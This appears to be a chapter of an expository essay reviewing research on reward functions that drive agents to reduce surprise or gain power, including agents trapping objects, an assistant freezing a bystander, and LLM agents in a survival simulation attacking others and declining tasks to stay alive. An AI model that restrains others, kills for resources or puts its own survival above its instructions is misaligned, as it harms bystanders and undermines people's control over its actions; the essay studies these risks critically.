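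Other environments contained enemies. In scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, the agent learned to avoid fireballs. In a maze with pursuers, it looked for a door to a room they couldn't enter, but found one only when it was also rewarded for exploring. In the Atari game *Assault*, it hid on the left and shot ships, and in *Carnival* it reduced the number of moving objects. The estimated entropy was 125 in *Assault*, compared with 182 for an agent that acted at random, and 108 compared with 131 in *Carnival*. In *River Raid* it was higher than the random agent's, at 275 compared with 269, so the training didn't make every world more predictable.

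The same reward therefore led agents to dodge, shelter and shoot. The formula doesn't favour gentler methods, so an agent probably learned whichever method worked best among those its game allowed.

The reward doesn't guarantee self-preservation either. In Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because that returned them to a familiar starting position, so Berseth and colleagues made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, stacking all the pieces in one tower ended the game quickly with little variation, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss.

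How surprising a state is also depends on what the agent is used to. Berseth and colleagues preloaded the model's memory with an image of a checkerboard, and the agent then tried to arrange its blocks in that pattern. By extension, an agent with memories of a busy street might try to keep the street looking familiar. But it would still earn more reward if the street stopped changing, just as a Tetris cell that never changes yields more reward than one that is full half the time.

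Later work added the predictability reward to an ordinary task's reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) does this in a simulated energy-pricing problem, where a weight of about 0.12 on predictability worked best. Energy use became more consistent than with the task reward alone.

### Hiding from things, watching them and stopping them

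An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprises by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two rooms, one empty and one with moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. When the researchers applied the *SMiRL* reward to what the agent saw, it often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

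They therefore designed an agent that keeps track of things it can't currently see. At each step it has a belief qₜ, which gives a probability to every state of its internal description of the world. It also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The main reward, which they call IC2, is

r = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent gets the highest reward, zero, when its current belief matches its average belief.

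Rhinehart and colleagues compared this with other rewards based on the same beliefs. The *certainty* reward is the negative entropy of the current belief. The *niche creation* reward is high when the agent currently believes in states that have also been likely on average. The differences are easiest to see with a single particle that can be in any of four cells. In bits, the long-run rewards per step are:

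| Situation | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped the particle and knows where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The particle visits all four cells equally and the agent always sees it | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| The particle moves and the agent never has any idea where it is | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Under the certainty reward, watching the particle earns as much as stopping it. Niche creation gives the full reward only if the particle stays still. IC2 adds a bonus for uncertainty, which Rhinehart and colleagues included to encourage exploration. As a result, an agent that remains equally ignorant throughout also gets the full reward. But any glimpse of the particle changes the agent's belief, and stopping the particle is then a reliable way to keep that belief steady.

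The IC2 agents searched for the particles and stopped them. In a scene from Doom, the agent stood in the middle of an arena while monsters approached, and it could only turn or shoot. It learned to rotate in one direction and shoot them. After training, Rhinehart and colleagues ran each method 150 times in each environment, and IC2 was one of the two best at controlling the moving objects.

A third environment contained a bouncing box that the agent could freeze or trap. The IC2 agent usually went up to the box and froze it. Another agent was rewarded for both niche creation and gaining information about the world. It tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing in the small gap. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent let the box keep moving a little because the movement still provided information. An agent rewarded only for information generally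 found the moving objects and watched them without interfering.

This bears on the argument that an AI might spare people because they are a source of new patterns. The agent rewarded only for information left its sources alone, but the one also rewarded for stability confined its source, a box, and kept it moving. A box is a very simple source and can't resist, but the result shows that an interest in observing something doesn't by itself protect its freedom.

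Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with rewards of this kind would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because each is a source of uncertainty to the others. Without safeguards, such agents might also learn to trap or destroy living things, unless they estimated that cooperating would avoid more uncertainty. The experiments contained only particles, a box and monsters in a game, so they did not test these predictions. The paper's opening illustration shows an agent building a fence around a wandering goat. Killing the goat would make it at least as predictable, so the agent would need some other reason to choose the fence.

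### Rewarding options

*Empowerment*, which Turner and colleagues considered and rejected as a measure of power, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its own future observations. In the notation of Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, slightly simplified, it is

E(r) = max I(Sₜ₊ₙ ; Aₜⁿ | r)

Here *r* is the current state of the world, Aₜⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent perceives afterwards. The mutual information *I* measures how much we learn about the outcome from knowing the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

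Suppose a character can move one step north, south, east or west. On open ground, the four moves lead to four different places, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are three outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If every move sends it to a random square, with the same odds whichever move it chooses, its empowerment is zero, however many squares it could land on.

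POWER is the average, over many goals, of the best rewards an agent could get. Empowerment doesn't involve rewards, so a person whose AI does everything for her can have very high POWER and no empowerment.

The two measures also differ when an agent has many options. Losing half of the outcomes it can reach with certainty always reduces an agent's empowerment by one bit, but in the earlier example of a hub with 100 end states, the same loss barely reduced POWER. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have a much stronger reason to keep many options open than one that didn't know its goal yet.

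Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted computer-controlled opponents that could adapt to new games without new instructions. The player in their test game has to reach a goal tile in a dungeon. At each turn, the opponent looks three steps ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × influence on the player

The last term measures how much the opponent's actions can affect what the player perceives. It keeps the opponent close enough to interfere later. The researchers also made injured characters less effective, so that half of a character's actions fail when it has half its health. Otherwise, a wound might not reduce the player's empowerment within three steps, and the opponent would have no reason to inflict one.

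The resulting characters behaved as adversaries and used whatever features and abilities each version of the game gave them. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe the study as qualitative and exploratory, so it doesn't establish how often each behaviour occurs. Killing the player and trapping her completely both reduce her empowerment to zero, but the formula's small last term favours trapping her, because the opponent can still influence a living player.

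According to *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018), a companion that maximises the player's empowerment has a motive to protect and help the player. Reversing the sign on the player's empowerment reverses this behaviour. To test an agent that cared only about its own options, researchers would have to set the weight on the player's empowerment to zero and let the player obstruct the agent.

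Rhinehart and colleagues ran a limited version of such a test by comparing their agents with one that sought only its own empowerment. That agent didn't stop or trap the moving objects, and it looked at them only somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. But the particles and the box posed no threat to it, so controlling them would not have made it safer.

### An assistant that froze a bystander

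In their experiments with a user and a bystander, Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's current goal and help with it. They also varied what an assistant could do. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's goal |
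|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives is small enough to be due to chance. The last row shows by far the largest difference. Yang and colleagues examined a layout from that condition and saw the assistant repeatedly freeze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Their explanation is that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes.

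This is close to the harsher route in Ashby's game, in which a regulator gains control by reducing the disturbances at their source. The assistant got no reward for making the world predictable or for restricting the bystander, but learned to restrict the bystander because that helped with something else. Of the experiments in this section that trained agents with rewards, this one gives the best evidence that an agent can restrain another actor for the sake of an unrelated goal. But the assistant had a reliable way to freeze someone without penalty, and its objective put no value on that person. Freezing lasted only three steps at a time and the assistant couldn't kill anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have preferred to remove the bystander.

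The low figure for the other objective in the last row may partly reflect how the experiment was set up. Yang and colleagues calculate the user's empowerment as if the bystander will go on moving at random, and they think this reduces the assistant's incentive to freeze it. The comparison may also contribute, because an assistant that acts at random presumably freezes the bystander now and then, which would make the trained assistant look better.

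In other layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander less directly. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This neglect left the bystander worse off than it would have been with an assistant that moved at random and sometimes freed it.

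Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals with this reward.

### Rewarding an AI for everyone's power

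In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose extending this idea to whole populations, with an AI that maximises an aggregate of human power over the long term. To measure a person's power in bits, they take the probability that she could reach each of many possible goals, apply an exponent greater than 1 to each probability, add the results and take the base-2 logarithm. They then combine people's scores, giving extra weight to those with little power. In one version, before a final adjustment, raising someone from 0 bits to 1 counts eight times as much as raising someone else from 3 bits to 4.

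This protects people's ability to choose more directly than a reward for variety would, but it doesn't always favour more possible outcomes. If we square the probabilities, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 4 × (1/2)² = 1 before the logarithm, and so 0 bits. An AI that replaced the coin tosses with the certain outcomes would halve the number of possible outcomes while increasing the person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty for people.

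They cautiously suggest that such an objective might be safer than giving an AI a direct utility function. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining people's abilities to attain different goals across individuals and over time. Both proposals need a model of how people behave, so an AI with a poor one could misjudge who was gaining or losing power.

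### Language models short of food

None of these experiments shows what an agent does about its own survival if nobody gives it a goal. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied this in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents competing for resources. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1. A food source supplies 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

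At each step, a language model reads a description of its surroundings, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. Its instructions include the rules but no command to survive. Masumori and Ikegami used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which newer models have since replaced.

Over 1,000 steps with food available and a limit of 60 agents, behaviour varied between models. GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more often when they shared less often. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce frequently and shared very little. Once they had plenty of energy, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

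To test scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran this with the ordinary instructions and again with one extra sentence, which told the model that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
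| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent announced its attack with the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Killing the other agent at once would let the attacker survive roughly 20 more steps if it stood still, but then it would starve too. Agents usually attacked to take resources, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, although one also mentioned that the other agent had already attacked it.

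Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models survival-oriented habits. They also say that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't show a simple relationship between size and aggression. Five of the eight models never attacked when resources were scarce, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami count among the larger models.

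The results are also uncertain because the samples were probably small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one when the researchers added the sentence about a game. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

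If the effect is real, GPT-4o's aggression in the ordinary condition may reflect a genuine survival instinct, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest, since it mostly disappeared when the model took the situation for a game. But GPT-4o may instead have been continuing whichever story the instructions suggested. Stories about two starving strangers often contain violence, and the instructions contained many cues for such a story. They told each agent that it could "attack and kill" others for their energy. In the example printed in the paper, they also listed the agent's descendants, who had attacked it and how many steps it had survived, and asked for its thoughts and feelings. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they used milder words for attacking, but the other cues remained.

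Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models had formed goals or were matching patterns. The answer matters mainly for predicting what AIs would do in other settings. A model that kills because it is imitating a desperate character has still removed another agent. But if the behaviour depends on the story, we can't expect it to carry over to an AI that runs a warehouse or writes software, where the surrounding text suggests a different role.

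They also tested what happens when survival conflicts with a task by telling each agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one condition, the only route crossed poison that they said would soon kill the agent. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in every trial on the safe route but in only a third of trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed it.

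Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival before the task. However, the three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 cells on average through the poison, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe route, which may mean they died before reaching the treasure. A model that expected this could have turned back because it couldn't collect the treasure if it died. That would be self-preservation for the sake of the task, as Omohundro's argument predicts, without requiring a survival instinct. A version of the experiment in which the agent was certain to deliver the treasure before it died would distinguish the two explanations.
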